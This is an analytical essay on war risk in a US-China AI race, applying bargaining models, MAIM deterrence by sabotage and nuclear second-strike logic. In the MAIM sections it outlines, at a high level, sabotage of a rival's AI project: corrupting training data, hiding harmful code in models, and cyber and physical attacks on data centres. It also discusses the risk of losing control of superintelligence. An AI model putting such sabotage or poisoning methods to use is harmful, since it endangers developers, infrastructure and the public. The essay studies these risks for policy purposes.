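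Fearon found this pattern by sorting the wars by length and looking for what the long ones had in common. He regretted not setting some cases aside to test it. If the explanation is right, the credibility of a promise depends on the pressures the stronger side will face later as well as on its power. An AI leader whose public or military expects it to exploit its advantage would have more trouble reassuring a rival than a leader with little to gain from exploiting it.

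### Can the leader grow slowly enough to keep the peace?

Most of these models take the shift in power as given. *Monopolizing Violence and Consolidating Power* (Powell 2013) lets the rising side choose how fast it happens. In each period, a government facing an armed opposition decides how much to offer it and how quickly to weaken it. The opposition either accepts or fights to disrupt the process. In many cases, the government buys the opposition off and eliminates it as fast as it can without provoking a war.

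In the simplified model, for example, a laggard with a 0.3 chance of winning a war will accept a drop to 0.21 next year if it gets the whole of this year's prize. The following year it will accept a drop to 0.11 on the same terms. By then it can expect so little from war that about an eighth of one year's prize will persuade it to give up the rest. The leader has removed its rival in three steps without a fight, and what the laggard receives is worth 2 in total today, exactly what it could have got from war. A single drop from 0.3 to 0.1 would have led to war.

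The laggard does not need to trust the leader here, because at each step it can still fight if the leader goes too fast. But the laggard has to anticipate the next step, and the leader has to be able to hold back. Recursive self-improvement could make both difficult, since even the leader may not know how much its next system will speed up research.

Powell also found a case in which the rising side prefers to fight. A government that monopolises force may gain from the extra economic activity that greater security brings, which Powell called *contingent spoils*. The government buys the opposition off if these spoils are small, but tries to defeat it militarily if they are large. An AI leader would therefore not always be content to wait. If it expected very large benefits from having no rival, such as no longer having to pay for deterrence, it would forgo them during each year of gradual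 progress.

Fighting over a shift in power can also come in several rounds rather than one decisive war. In Powell (2012), *Persistent Fighting and Shifting Power*, factions fight while power is shifting rapidly, partly to hold off the shift, and they can settle and later fight again. A laggard that repeatedly sabotages an AI project would fit this pattern better than one that stakes everything on a single attack.

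### Japan in 1941

Japan's attack on the United States is the best-known case of a much weaker state going to war with a rival that was pulling ahead. In July 1940 Congress voted to enlarge the American navy by about 70%. Japan's fleet had about 70% of the American navy's strength in late 1941, and Japanese planners expected that to fall to about 50% by 1943 and 30% by 1944. If Japan was going to fight the American navy, waiting would not improve its odds.

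Oil made the decision more urgent. Japan bought much of its oil from the United States. In June 1941 Germany invaded the Soviet Union, which reduced the threat to Japan from the north, and in July Japan began to advance into Southeast Asia to secure oil and other resources. American officials feared that Japan might also attack the Soviet Union and help Germany defeat it, leaving the two to dominate Europe and Asia. The United States responded to the advance by cutting off all oil sales. Japan's reserves would last perhaps two years, after which its fleet would be useless whatever its size. After months of negotiation, Japan attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor on 7 December.

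The naval figures fit the theory, but other parts of the case do not. Japan's economy had been gaining on America's. Monteiro and Debs put it at 15% of the American economy in 1929 and 23% in 1940, and therefore treat Japan as a rising power. Japan was rising when measured by output but declining when measured by warships.

The coming shift is also fixed in the models, while the oil embargo was an American decision made in response to Japan's expansion. The United States could have reversed it, so the two sides could negotiate over the embargo as well as the division of a prize. Finally, Japan had a low chance of winning a long war against an economy four times its size. In the simplified model, a side whose chance of winning is 0.2 or less accepts any decline.

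Some historians conclude that the decision was irrational and that Japanese leaders were far too optimistic. Others argue that the leaders knew the risks but thought peace would be worse.

### Why might a weak state fight when a stronger one holds it down?

Monteiro and Debs take the second view and offer a reason why peace could have been so bad for Japan. In their model, a powerful state, the hegemon, controls resources or markets that a weaker state, the challenger, needs to grow. The challenger invests and produces something, and the hegemon then takes whatever it can. More investment would give the hegemon more to take, but it cannot commit to leaving the challenger enough of the proceeds.

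Suppose an investment of *I* produces 2√*I*. A challenger that could keep everything it produced would invest 1, produce 2 and gain 1. If it has a 0.3 chance of winning a war, it can secure only about 30% of what it produces. Its best choice is then to invest 0.09, which produces 0.6. The two sides together gain 0.51, so almost half of the possible gain is lost. With this formula the loss is (1 − *p*)², where *p* is the challenger's chance of winning, so the loss under peace is larger when the challenger is weaker.

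A war would settle who controls the resources, and the winner could then invest as much as it liked. In the two-period version of the model, war follows if

δ(1 − *p*)² > (1 + δ)*c*,

where *p* is the challenger's chance of winning in the second period and *c* is what the two sides together lose by fighting in each period. With δ = 0.9 and each side losing 0.1, war follows if *p* is below about 0.35. A challenger whose chance is going to rise from 0.2 to 0.3 will still not reach that level, so there is war even though the challenger is the rising side.

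This reverses the earlier result that very weak sides accept any decline, because here peace is wasteful, and most wasteful when the challenger is weakest. Either side may attack once no deal satisfies both, so the model does not determine which one starts the war.

Monteiro and Debs expect less danger where the challenger has a large economic sphere of its own, or where institutions such as the World Trade Organization make it harder for the hegemon to single out one country. They do not claim that economic motives alone caused the war.

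Their model is relevant to AI because the United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China. These controls can help an American lead compound, but they also make peace less valuable to China. If Chinese leaders came to believe the restrictions would never end, their position would be closer to Japan's in the autumn of 1941 than to that of a patient fast follower. China would have less reason to fight if it could make enough chips itself.

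The comparison is limited because Japan hoped to capture oil fields it could use, whereas a war over Taiwan could destroy the factories that are central to AI chip production. Bombing American data centres would not give China the AI systems that run in them. War would then leave the winner less able to invest than the model assumes. Sabotage would slow the leader without giving the laggard the resources it lacks.

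### Cutting corners to catch up

A laggard that does not want to fight can try to race, but it may skip safety work to save time. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Hendrycks and the technology executives Schmidt and Wang discuss this risk for *superintelligence*, AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. They fear that officials might accept a 10% or greater chance of losing control of such a system rather than fall behind a rival. Before the first atomic test, by contrast, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million.

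A small calculation shows why the laggard may accept more risk. Suppose finishing first is worth 1 and finishing second is worth 0.2, while a loss of control leaves both sides with nothing. A careful laggard has a 0.1 chance of finishing first, so its expected value is 0.28. By neglecting safety it can raise that chance to 0.3, but if it finishes first, it loses control of its system with probability *r*. Its expected value is then 0.44 − 0.3*r*, which is higher than 0.28 as long as *r* is below about 0.53.

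The leader, with a 0.9 chance of finishing first, has an expected payoff of 0.92 if it is careful. Even to guarantee a win, it would neglect safety only if the risk of losing control were below 0.08. The laggard tolerates more than six times as much risk because it has less to lose.

This result assumes that cutting corners makes the laggard faster. If it doesn't, the laggard has no reason to do so. A laggard with almost no chance of winning would accept even greater risks, but it would seldom finish first, so it would add little to the overall danger. The worst case is a laggard that is clearly behind but could still win by gambling. The result also assumes that the leader stays careful. If the laggard expects the leader to be reckless, finishing second is worth less, so the laggard will take more risk.

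If the laggard could rely on getting 0.7 instead of 0.2 for finishing second, the greatest risk it would accept would fall from 53% to 20%. A believable promise to treat the laggard well would therefore protect the leader too, since a loss of control anywhere could harm both sides, but a compounding lead makes that promise hard to believe.

### Will rivals sabotage any bid for dominance?

Hendrycks and colleagues think a laggard would act before finding out how the leader would treat it. If a rival builds superintelligence and loses control of it, everyone's survival is at risk. If the rival keeps control, it may be able to dominate everyone else. A state that expects one of these outcomes has reason to stop the project, even if it cannot tell which is more likely.

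They call the resulting standoff *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Any state that bids aggressively for dominance through AI must expect its rivals to disable the project. They think the leading AI powers are already in this standoff, whether or not governments have recognised it, and that it could hold without lengthy treaty negotiations.

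A state could escalate its attacks in steps, starting by spying on the rival's developers. It could then use insiders or hackers to damage the project secretly, for instance by corrupting training data or making chips fail more often. Training runs are unpredictable even without interference, so the rival might mistake the damage for an ordinary fault. Next would come open cyberattacks on data centres and the power plants that supply them, followed by physical attacks on the same targets. As a last resort, the state could threaten things unrelated to AI.

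Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the leader could not easily protect itself. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles. An underground one could take three to five times as long to build, and spies or hackers might still get in. They conclude that a national project to build superintelligence first, modelled on the Manhattan Project, would provoke an attack before it succeeded.

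MAIM would address the commitment problem by letting the laggard limit the leader's growth directly instead of relying on the leader's later restraint. An exposed data centre serves as a hostage, because the leader has a reason to keep its word as long as the laggard can destroy it. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want the two sides to agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences in 1972.

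A leader whose advantage is growing has the opposite incentive, because a better-protected project can keep growing without the laggard's consent. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND's Mazarr raises the related objection that if one side can reach superintelligence before an attack arrives, it may be able to prevent the attack. The leader could then respond to the threat of sabotage by hurrying instead of holding back. Mazarr adds that MAIM reverses Cold War deterrence. In his view, peace then rested on each side's ability to retaliate, so that neither could gain by striking first, while MAIM depends on a standing threat to strike first.

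### Would the laggard notice in time?

Sabotage works as a deterrent only if the laggard can tell that a dangerous project is under way. Mazarr doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war. Hendrycks and colleagues had already argued that spying on most AI companies would require only an unknown security flaw in iPhones or in the messaging program Slack. They also suggest that the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand inspections. AI systems might carry out these inspections and report only whether a site was building a forbidden model.

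Oscar Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* separates two tasks that are conflated in this exchange. China can probably follow technical progress in American laboratories, since their security is unlikely to keep its spies out. Working out what that progress will mean for military power is much harder, because it has no precedent. Influential people in China also seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. If they are wrong, China might know what American laboratories are building and still fail to act.

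Delaney thinks an acceleration over months or years would give China time to respond, though a faster one might not. He sees about a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence.

This expectation does not seem widespread now. According to Mazarr, most reports on official Chinese views describe a gradual competition in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. As long as Chinese officials see it that way, China has little reason to attack. The danger would come if they suddenly changed their minds, which could happen without any change in the actual lead.

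### Would sabotage delay the leader enough?

Delaying its rival is worth more to a laggard facing a compounding lead than to a leader trying to protect an eroding one, because the laggard can use the delay to close the gap, while the leader only postpones the day when its rival catches up. Suppose the laggard is six months behind and capability doubles every month, so the leader is ahead by a factor of 64. Sabotage that stops the leader for two months while the laggard keeps going cuts the lag to four months and the factor to 16. If capability doubled only every four months, the same sabotage would cut the factor from about 2.8 to 2.

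Delaney counts China's attacks as effective if they delay American AI by at least six months. Since most estimates put China three to nine months behind, a delay of that length could wipe out the lead unless the United States set Chinese projects back in return.

Whether China could cause such a delay is uncertain. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues argued that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. The United States might also continue its work underground, or spread a training run over many sites. Delaney replies that computing power is still concentrated in relatively few places, and that moving or protecting it would take time, during which China could catch up. China could also hide harmful code in American models, or claim to have done so. The American military might then hesitate to rely on systems that worked well.

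These arguments favour an early attack, before the leader has dispersed its computers. But early on, the laggard also has the least evidence that the lead will compound.

### Would it lead to a wider war?

The threat is credible only if the laggard is willing to risk retaliation. Delaney notes that nuclear-armed rivals have so far avoided major direct wars, and that an attack on American soil could provoke a fierce response. Data centres also serve businesses and armed forces, so the United States might see an attack on them as a much wider assault than China intended. Chinese leaders could find it hard to order such an attack even if they thought the strategic case was strong. A war over Taiwan would change this, because the two countries would already be fighting.

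To limit the danger, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make the ladder of attacks common knowledge, so that neither side mistakes a limited act for the start of a war. They also want states to develop better cyberweapons as an alternative to missiles, and to build data centres far from cities.

Delaney estimates about a 60% chance that China, if it expected to lose its power, would carry out effective attacks, and about a 60% chance that the United States would then back down. Combined with his first estimate, these give MAIM about a 25% chance of working as a restraint. The same figures imply about a 17% chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down. These are one person's guesses, but even someone who takes MAIM seriously can think it is less likely than not to work and carries a substantial risk of the outcome it is meant to prevent.

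China has a better chance of stopping American AI development without a war if it also accepts limits on its own. If it kept racing while sabotaging American projects, the United States would conclude that China was trying to take the lead. Delaney expects that a China worried enough to attack would be willing to slow its own development in return for an American slowdown. Russia may have a stronger motive for sabotage than China, because it has little hope of competing in AI by other means, but it would have less AI development to give up in exchange.

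### What would count as going too far?

No single step turns an ordinary AI project into a threat to a rival's survival, whereas a nuclear attack is a distinct event. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small advances, at different times in different fields. Without a clear threshold, each side would watch the other with near paranoia, and a misunderstanding could start a war.

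The leader could exploit this by adding computing power and enlarging its training runs a little at a time, so that no single increase seemed worth a fight. This resembles the gradual consolidation in Powell's model, except that there the laggard sees each step coming and receives something in return. An AI leader that moved slowly enough to avoid notice would not have to give the laggard anything.

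Delaney lists two replies to the objection. Uncertainty can itself deter. Russia does not know exactly which intrusion into NATO airspace would lead a member to shoot down its aircraft, but it would probably be bolder if it knew that none would. The laggard can also make its limits clear as it goes, starting with minor sabotage and stopping if the leader slows down.

These replies are more convincing if AI progress is slow. NATO and Russia can learn from many small incidents, each of which barely changes the balance of power. If AI research accelerates sharply, the laggard may have time for only one or two warnings before sabotage stops working. Mazarr thinks such a sharp acceleration is unlikely. If he is right, the laggard has little motive to attack and MAIM is mostly unnecessary. But if research does accelerate sharply, his criticism that the trigger is unclear becomes more serious.

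### How could a rising leader reassure its rival?

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. He also wants the United States to show restraint in using new AI capabilities, so that others do not fear subjugation, and to hide, disperse and harden its AI infrastructure. He acknowledges that there is too little trust for such promises to be enough on their own.

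For the laggard, the two parts of this plan conflict. Hardening makes the American programme safer from attack, but it also removes one of the few ways China could punish a broken promise. If the lead compounds, China would be giving up the option of sabotage in return for restraint that the United States could later abandon. If AI advances gradually and the lead stays modest, China gives up much less, because it keeps other ways to defend its interests.

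A promise can also survive if the leader has little to gain by breaking it. Delaney points out that even a state certain to defeat its rival might lose a lot by doing so. A confrontation would divert resources from a rapidly growing economy and end profitable trade, and a few surviving nuclear weapons could still destroy American cities. In the opening example, the leader would have to give up about a ninth of the prize each year. If it would lose more than that by taking the share by force, it would keep its promise out of self-interest. But a growing lead may also reduce the losses from using force, so a laggard cannot be sure that this incentive will last.

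Delaney suggests that the United States could bind itself more directly, through its own AI systems. It could publish rules that forbid those systems to help overthrow foreign governments and require them to block any attempt to build a new system without the same rules. He doubts that the United States would accept this. China would also need to confirm that every powerful American system followed the rules, including any secret ones.

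## How much power would an AI lead confer, and what if the two sides disagree?

A lead in AI creates a commitment problem only if the leader can turn it into power over its rival. If better AI barely changes who would win a war, a change in the lead gives neither side much reason to attack. But a state may attack because it wrongly expects power to shift, and two rivals may disagree about which of them is gaining.

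### What nuclear weapons changed

Fearon, whose 1995 article set out the commitment problem, argues in the 2025 collection by Kreps and colleagues that even very advanced AI is unlikely to help a state take much territory from a nuclear-armed rival. He intends the argument to cover everything from today's systems to superintelligence.

Before nuclear weapons, a state usually had to defeat its enemy's army to destroy the cities behind it. A state's safety therefore depended on the size of its forces, which depended on the size of its economy. A state has a *secure second strike* if its nuclear forces would survive an attack and could still destroy the attacker's cities. Such a state doesn't need to match its enemy's army. North Korea has 7% of the US population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite safe from invasion, and American superiority has not forced it to give them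 up.

Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the outcome. A crisis between nuclear states is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A side that is losing on the battlefield can still raise its bid, so how much each side cares matters at least as much as how strong it is.

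AI could change this only by enabling the leader to destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike, or to defend almost perfectly against them. Fearon thinks both will remain out of reach.

### Could AI make a disarming strike or a perfect defence possible?

A disarming strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at almost the same time. Suppose an attacker has an independent 99% chance of destroying each of 200 launchers. Its chance of destroying all 200 is only about 13%. To raise that to 90%, it would need a success rate of about 99.95% against each launcher.

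Nobody could rehearse such an attack under real conditions. A disarming strike happens once, so planners can't improve it through daily use the way engineers can improve an air traffic system. AI might produce better simulations, but they would still rest on untested assumptions, and a government would have no good way to tell whether a forecast of success was right. Fearon also cites the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who argues that combining the signals from many sensors to find every weapon may be too hard for any computer. The defender can make it harder with decoys.

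A cyberattack might disable the systems that control the weapons instead of the weapons themselves. Fearon expects most such damage to be temporary. The defender could also cut these systems off from outside networks and protect the remaining radio links with codes printed on paper.

A perfect defence faces even more countermeasures. Missiles can change course at random, and decoys can overwhelm tracking systems. A state could also attack without using missiles, by smuggling small bombs into its rival's cities, as criminals smuggle drugs, or by sending them into ports in undersea drones. Worries about American missile defences appear to have contributed to Russia's development of a long-range nuclear torpedo.

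Fearon makes one exception, for AI that could control people's minds or blackmail the officers and leaders in charge of nuclear weapons. He does not know what a state could do about that. He thinks such an ability is unlikely and would cause worse problems than the loss of nuclear deterrence.

This argument explains why a leader would not attack better than it reassures a laggard. The laggard cannot test whether its forces would survive a first strike, just as the leader cannot test the strike itself. Some of the countermeasures are also dangerous. For instance, a state could program its missiles to need no contact after launch so that an enemy could not take them over, but then it could not call them back.

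### What this does to the motive to attack

Under the simplified condition for war, a laggard with a 0.3 chance of winning fights if that chance is about to fall by more than about 0.089. If a compounding lead would cut the chance to 0.05, the laggard's war value would drop from 0.2 a year to zero, so it would attack. If a secure second strike keeps the chance from falling below 0.25, its war value drops by only 0.05, to 0.15. The leader can compensate the laggard for that loss out of this year's prize, so the laggard has no motive to attack.

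A fall of the same size could still provoke a leader whose advantage is eroding. A leader with a 0.7 chance of winning has a threshold of only 0.044, so it would attack to prevent a fall to 0.65. In this case, nuclear weapons keep the peace by making war more destructive. If fighting does damage worth 0.15 of the prize each year instead of 0.1, the leader accepts the fall. Losing several large cities would presumably do much more damage than that.

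The 0.25 is an assumption, and Fearon's argument supports such a floor only where the laggard's vital interests are at stake.

### What a secure second strike does not protect

AI could still help a state win less important territory. Fearon notes that Azerbaijan used drones to help it conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, and that better targeting could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific early in an attack on Taiwan. In disputes like these, the state behind in AI could become much less likely to win.

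But a smaller prize is also less worth fighting for. If the prize is worth a third as much and the war does the same damage, that damage rises from 0.1 to 0.3 of the prize's value. A laggard with a 0.3 chance of winning then expects no net gain from fighting. Expecting to lose lesser disputes is therefore a weak reason for open war, though it may justify a less damaging kind of attack.

The leader can also gain influence if other countries depend on its AI economically. Fearon's conclusion is about what a state can gain by military action, and a country cannot credibly threaten nuclear war over the price of AI services. Suppose a laggard would have an output of 1 with access to the leader's AI and 0.7 without it. The leader can charge almost 0.3 for access, however many nuclear weapons the laggard has. This gives the laggard a reason to build its own AI, but not to attack the systems it wants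 to use.

A state can also weaken its rival from within. Fearon expects AI to make propaganda more effective, though he thinks it will produce division and distrust rather than mass obedience. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes seven games, played between June 2025 and April 2026, in which China exploited American anger about AI and job losses before physically attacking AI infrastructure. Players acting as US officials struggled to decide who was responsible in time to respond. China was behind in AI in this scenario, so subversion does not necessarily favour the leader.

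Covert sabotage may be worth trying even when war is not. In the example with the floor at 0.25, the laggard still loses 0.05 a year from next year on, a loss worth 0.45 of one year's prize today. An attack with a one-in-ten chance of preventing that loss is worthwhile if it costs less than 0.045. The leader could easily give the laggard that much not to try, but it could not check whether the laggard had kept its word, so the unenforceable promise is the laggard's, even though the leader is the rising side.

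A threat to respond in kind may not deter a state that is losing the AI race. Mueller points out that such a state might willingly accept damage to its own AI in exchange for greater damage to its opponent's, because it has less AI to lose.

### The period before countermeasures

Fearon's countermeasures take time to build. If the leader's AI improved within months while the laggard needed years to hide or replace its launchers, the laggard would be vulnerable in the meantime.

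But the leader would also need time. Even a brilliant design for a drone swarm is useless until factories produce the drones and soldiers learn to use them. Fearon expects these steps to involve thousands of decisions by people and organisations with conflicting interests. The laggard is in danger only if the leader can turn better AI into usable forces faster than the laggard can adapt.

Fearon guesses that AI would favour the defender in a conventional war, because attacking troops have to cross open ground under better-aimed fire. Hacking could also make both sides less willing to attack, since neither would know whether its own systems would work. But if only one side could find every flaw in its own systems and disable its rival's systems, it might gain a large temporary advantage.

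Fearon thinks a leader would be unlikely to launch a planned nuclear strike during such a period. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears the other is about to strike first. A temporary advantage could make this pre-emptive problem worse even if neither side wants a preventive war.

### Leaders act on what they expect

Even if Fearon is right about AI, governments may not believe him. Mueller holds that stability depends less on the speed of progress towards AGI, and what AGI would really do, than on what leaders believe about them. A leader who wrongly expects a rival to gain a disarming first strike has the same motive to attack as one who is right.

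In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) attribute the danger of an all-out race to the belief that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare defences against new AI-enabled weapons, whatever course the technology takes. In an interview published as RAND's *AGI Rideout* (2026), Frelinger called some fears about AGI "self-induced".

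Mueller advises a leader with an insecure rival not to exaggerate what AGI could do for its armed forces. He doubts that the US government could control the message, because AI companies have strong incentives to exaggerate in order to attract investment. Transformer recounts that Scale AI had already paid for a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that America must win "the AI War". Its chief executive at the time, Alexandr Wang, later co-wrote the proposal for deterrence by sabotage. Messages that help a company win support at home can also persuade a rival that it has little time left.

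Crisis games offer some evidence that such beliefs affect decisions. In Intelligence Rising, participants play governments and AI companies. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), the game's developers found that governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying transformative AI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes another exercise from RAND's series, in which players who believed in a first-mover advantage wanted more aggressive responses.

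RAND has also designed a game called Breakwater to study when rivals would attack each other's AI programmes, and how beliefs about how AI will develop affect the risks they take. On 29 April 2026 it published *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, an overview of the game with initial observations and hypotheses from early rounds. These are suggestions for further study, not test results. Games like this can reveal motives that planners have overlooked, but they cannot establish how often real governments would attack, because players do not face the consequences of the wars they start.

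### Is a long wait more dangerous than a fast race?

In the same collection, the political scientist Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, reach opposite conclusions about speed. Kreps thinks the period before AGI is the most dangerous, when governments know that something important is coming but can't tell how far their rivals have got. Satellites can help count missile sites, but progress in AI is hidden in private code, data and computing clusters, and governments tend to assume the worst about what they can't see.

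Kreps therefore argues that a faster transition could be safer, provided rivals can follow each other's progress, for example through published test results. She also hopes AGI could help leaders predict how a rival would interpret a threat.

Brundage sees speed as the problem, because the strategic situation could change within weeks or months, whereas the superpowers had years to develop ways of talking to each other and ideas such as mutual assured destruction. A state that thought its rival was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons might feel it had to attack at once, even with incomplete information.

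Suppose the ambiguous period lasts 20 years and carries a 2% risk of war each year. The risk of war over the whole period is then about 33%. Shortening the period to five years cuts this to about 10%, in line with Kreps's argument. But if the faster pace raises the yearly risk to 8%, the total is about 34%, so shortening the period doesn't reduce the risk.

The bargaining models mostly support Brundage, because a faster shift in power leaves less time for compensation. Openness can prevent a war over an imagined shift, but if the leader's advantage really is growing, openness might only convince the other side that it has to act.

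### Attacking a rival that may not be building anything

Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, argue that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investments that a state chooses to make, not from economic growth. If its rivals can see such an investment clearly, the result is peace, because, as Monteiro explains in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, a state that knows its build-up would provoke a preventive war decides not to begin the build-up.

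If the state can build in secret, it may hope to reveal its new strength only once its rival can no longer prevent it. The rival knows this, so it may attack without conclusive evidence.

A small example shows how this leads to mistaken attacks. Suppose a secret build-up would reduce the rival's payoff by 0.5, and an attack that is certain to stop it would reduce that payoff by 0.1. The rival attacks if it thinks the chance of a build-up is above 20%. If states never built in secret, rivals would never attack, and states would then be tempted to build in secret. In equilibrium, the state builds 20% of the time and the rival attacks some of the time. Since the rival cannot tell whether the state is building, four out of five attacks hit a state that was building nothing.

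Suppose cyberweapons then halve the cost of an attack to 0.05. The probability that the state builds falls to 10%, because its rival is more tempted to attack, but nine out of ten attacks are mistakes. Less costly and more precise ways to stop a rival's AI programme could therefore discourage secret projects while making a larger share of attacks unjustified.

Debs and Monteiro apply their theory to the Iraq War of 2003. Friedman notes in *War and Chance* that analysts overestimated the chance that Saddam Hussein was pursuing weapons of mass destruction. He argues that the most important judgments in international politics tend to be the most subjective.

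AI fits this theory only in part. A large data centre is hard to hide, but a rival cannot tell from satellite images whether its computers are running a chatbot or improving the next model. So a lead that compounds through better software is especially hard to see. Companies also build AI mainly for profit, not for military use, so a government might be unable or unwilling to stop them even if it knew that a rival might attack.

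Uncertainty about the future can instead make war less likely. *Peaceful Uncertainty* models states that have to estimate coming shifts in power from past and present capabilities. In this model, commitment problems still cause some wars, but fewer than the standard models predict. A government that judged AI by the record since 2023 would see a lag with no clear trend, and little reason to attack. It would also have no warning of an unprecedented acceleration.

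### When both sides think they are losing ground

Two rivals can agree about today's balance of power and still disagree about how it will change. Forecasts in the 2025 collection differ by decades on when AGI will arrive. Brundage predicted that computers would do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027, while Kreps expected full AGI to take another 15 to 30 years. Brundage and Kreps define AGI differently, but two governments could easily disagree as much.

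The table lists the side with a motive to attack in each case, assuming that any expected fall is large enough.

| | Laggard expects to catch up | Laggard expects to fall further behind |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader expects to be caught** | Leader | Both |
| **Leader expects to pull ahead** | Neither | Laggard |

Suppose the leader has a 0.7 chance of winning now and expects it to fall to 0.6. The laggard has a 0.3 chance and expects it to fall to 0.1. At most one of them can be right, but both expected falls exceed the thresholds of 0.044 and 0.089, so both have a motive to attack.

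Compensation cannot solve this. With the usual values, the leader would need 1.5 times this year's prize to prefer peace and the laggard would need twice the prize, for a total of 3.5 times what is available. If both sides agreed that the leader was declining, only the leader would need compensation, and the laggard could borrow the missing half of a prize against its future gains. But when neither side expects to gain, they have no future gains to borrow against.

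Exchanging information would help, because at least one side would learn it was wrong. The other might still have good reason to expect its own decline, so the exchange could leave one motive to attack instead of two. The exchange would also work only if each side believed what its rival disclosed, and a rising state has an obvious reason to play down its progress.

Americans seem more worried about China catching up than Chinese officials are about falling further behind, so present attitudes are closest to the top left of the table, where only the leader has a motive. If Chinese officials came to expect an intelligence explosion in the United States while Americans still feared being overtaken, both sides would have a motive.

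In the bottom left, both sides expect to gain, so both prefer to wait. At least one of them is mistaken, and the peace may end when one side discovers that it has been losing ground.

### A lead that widens and then narrows

A lead may also reverse. Better software could put the leader far ahead until progress levelled off, as Davidson expects it eventually would. A laggard with more factories could then catch up in software and overtake the leader in building robots and weapons. Fearon suggests that the most important military effects of AI may depend on which country uses it to make its defence industry far more efficient. He thinks a country's success in doing so will depend more on the abilities of its society and government than on AI.

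Suppose the laggard's chance of winning will fall from 0.3 to 0.1 next year, stay there for some years, and then return to 0.3. If the fall were permanent, the laggard would fight now. But if it receives all of this year's prize and can count on recovering, it will accept up to five years at 0.1 without fighting.

This result assumes that the leader sets the terms every year. After the laggard recovers, the leader still keeps 0.8 of the prize, as much as it could expect from a war at the peak of its power. If the recovering laggard could set the terms, the leader would keep only 0.6, so it would do better to attack while its chance of winning was 0.9. A laggard that foresaw this attack could not count on recovering, so it would fight now.

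A lead that reverses can therefore give each side a motive to act, first the laggard before the gap widens, and then the leader when the gap is about to close. But the leader has to recognise when its lead has peaked. In the 2025 collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe expect states to be very uncertain about how large a temporary lead is and how long it will last, which they think makes drastic action less attractive. A leader that still expects to gain will wait, and it may not learn that its advantage has peaked until the laggard has begun to catch up.

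## Under which trajectory is an agreement easier to reach and keep?

An agreement is probably easier to keep under an eroding lead, because the two sides may end up similar in strength, with each able to punish the other. Under a compounding lead, the laggard has more reason to sign early but gradually loses the ability to enforce the agreement. The table compares the two cases, using thresholds from the simplified condition for war.

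| | Eroding lead | Compounding lead |
|---|---|---|
| Who must be believed | Laggard | Leader |
| Who wants to settle early | Leader | Laggard |
| Who gains by delay | Laggard | Leader |
| What the rising side can offer now | Limits on its chips and factories, with inspections | Access to its AI, limits on its research, data centres left exposed to attack |
| What the declining side can offer now | Chips, technology, an end to trade restrictions | An end to theft and sabotage, raw materials, limits on its own AI programme |
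| How the deal would probably break | The laggard builds in secret, or demands new terms once it has caught up | The leader improves its software in secret, then takes back what it conceded |
| Fall in its chance of winning that would make the declining side attack | More than 0.044 for a leader at 0.7 | More than 0.089 for a laggard at 0.3 |

Neither agreement is easy to reach, because the rising side has to give up something it would otherwise gain. But a declining leader has more leverage, because it would probably win if it attacked, which makes its threat to attack more believable.

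### Terms that neither side would fight to change

Some deals can survive a shift in power without enforcement. In the earlier example, where the leader has a 0.7 chance of winning, both sides prefer a deal to war if it gives the laggard a share between 0.2 and 0.4. If the lead erodes until the leader's chance is 0.6, the range moves to 0.3–0.5. A fixed share between 0.3 and 0.4 lies in both ranges, so neither side would ever gain by fighting to change it. If the lead compounds until the leader's chance is 0.8, the range moves to 0.1–0.3, and a share between 0.2 and 0.3 would last.

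Such a split exists under either trajectory if the change in the odds is smaller than the two sides' combined cost of war, here 0.2. Under an eroding lead, the leader has to give the laggard at least 0.3 now, although it would settle for 0.2. Under a compounding lead, the leader has to keep giving the laggard at least 0.2 even once it would accept 0.1. Both cases assume the agreed terms stay in force unless one side fights. If the rising side can reopen the bargaining every year and dictate terms, it can still push its rival down to the least that rival would accept.

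After a larger shift, no fixed split lasts, and the declining side can count only on what it could get by force. A leader whose eroding lead leaves it with a 0.45 chance of winning can still defend 0.35 of the prize, but a laggard left with a 0.05 chance by a compounding lead can defend nothing. If a secure second strike kept the laggard's chance at 0.25 or higher, a laggard's share of between 0.2 and 0.35 would last even under a compounding lead.

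The promise also has to last longer if the lead is permanent. Patell and Guest (2026) point out in *Demonstrating Restraint* that a rival that expects an American advantage to be temporary needs American restraint only until the situation changes. A permanent advantage would require restraint from every later government. Officials change, and even the same officials may become more aggressive once dominance is within reach. A rival can learn little about future American restraint from how the United States behaves today, when other countries still constrain it.

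### Would a state fight to prevent a monopoly or to keep one?

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025), RAND's Burdette and Demelash asked whether AGI could tempt states into war. They assumed that rapid progress continues and examined the political consequences in three scenarios. They judged war unlikely, but thought a state was more likely to start one to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to keep another state from gaining one. The abstract of a later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, makes the same comparison for "preventive attacks", which would also cover strikes that do not lead to war.

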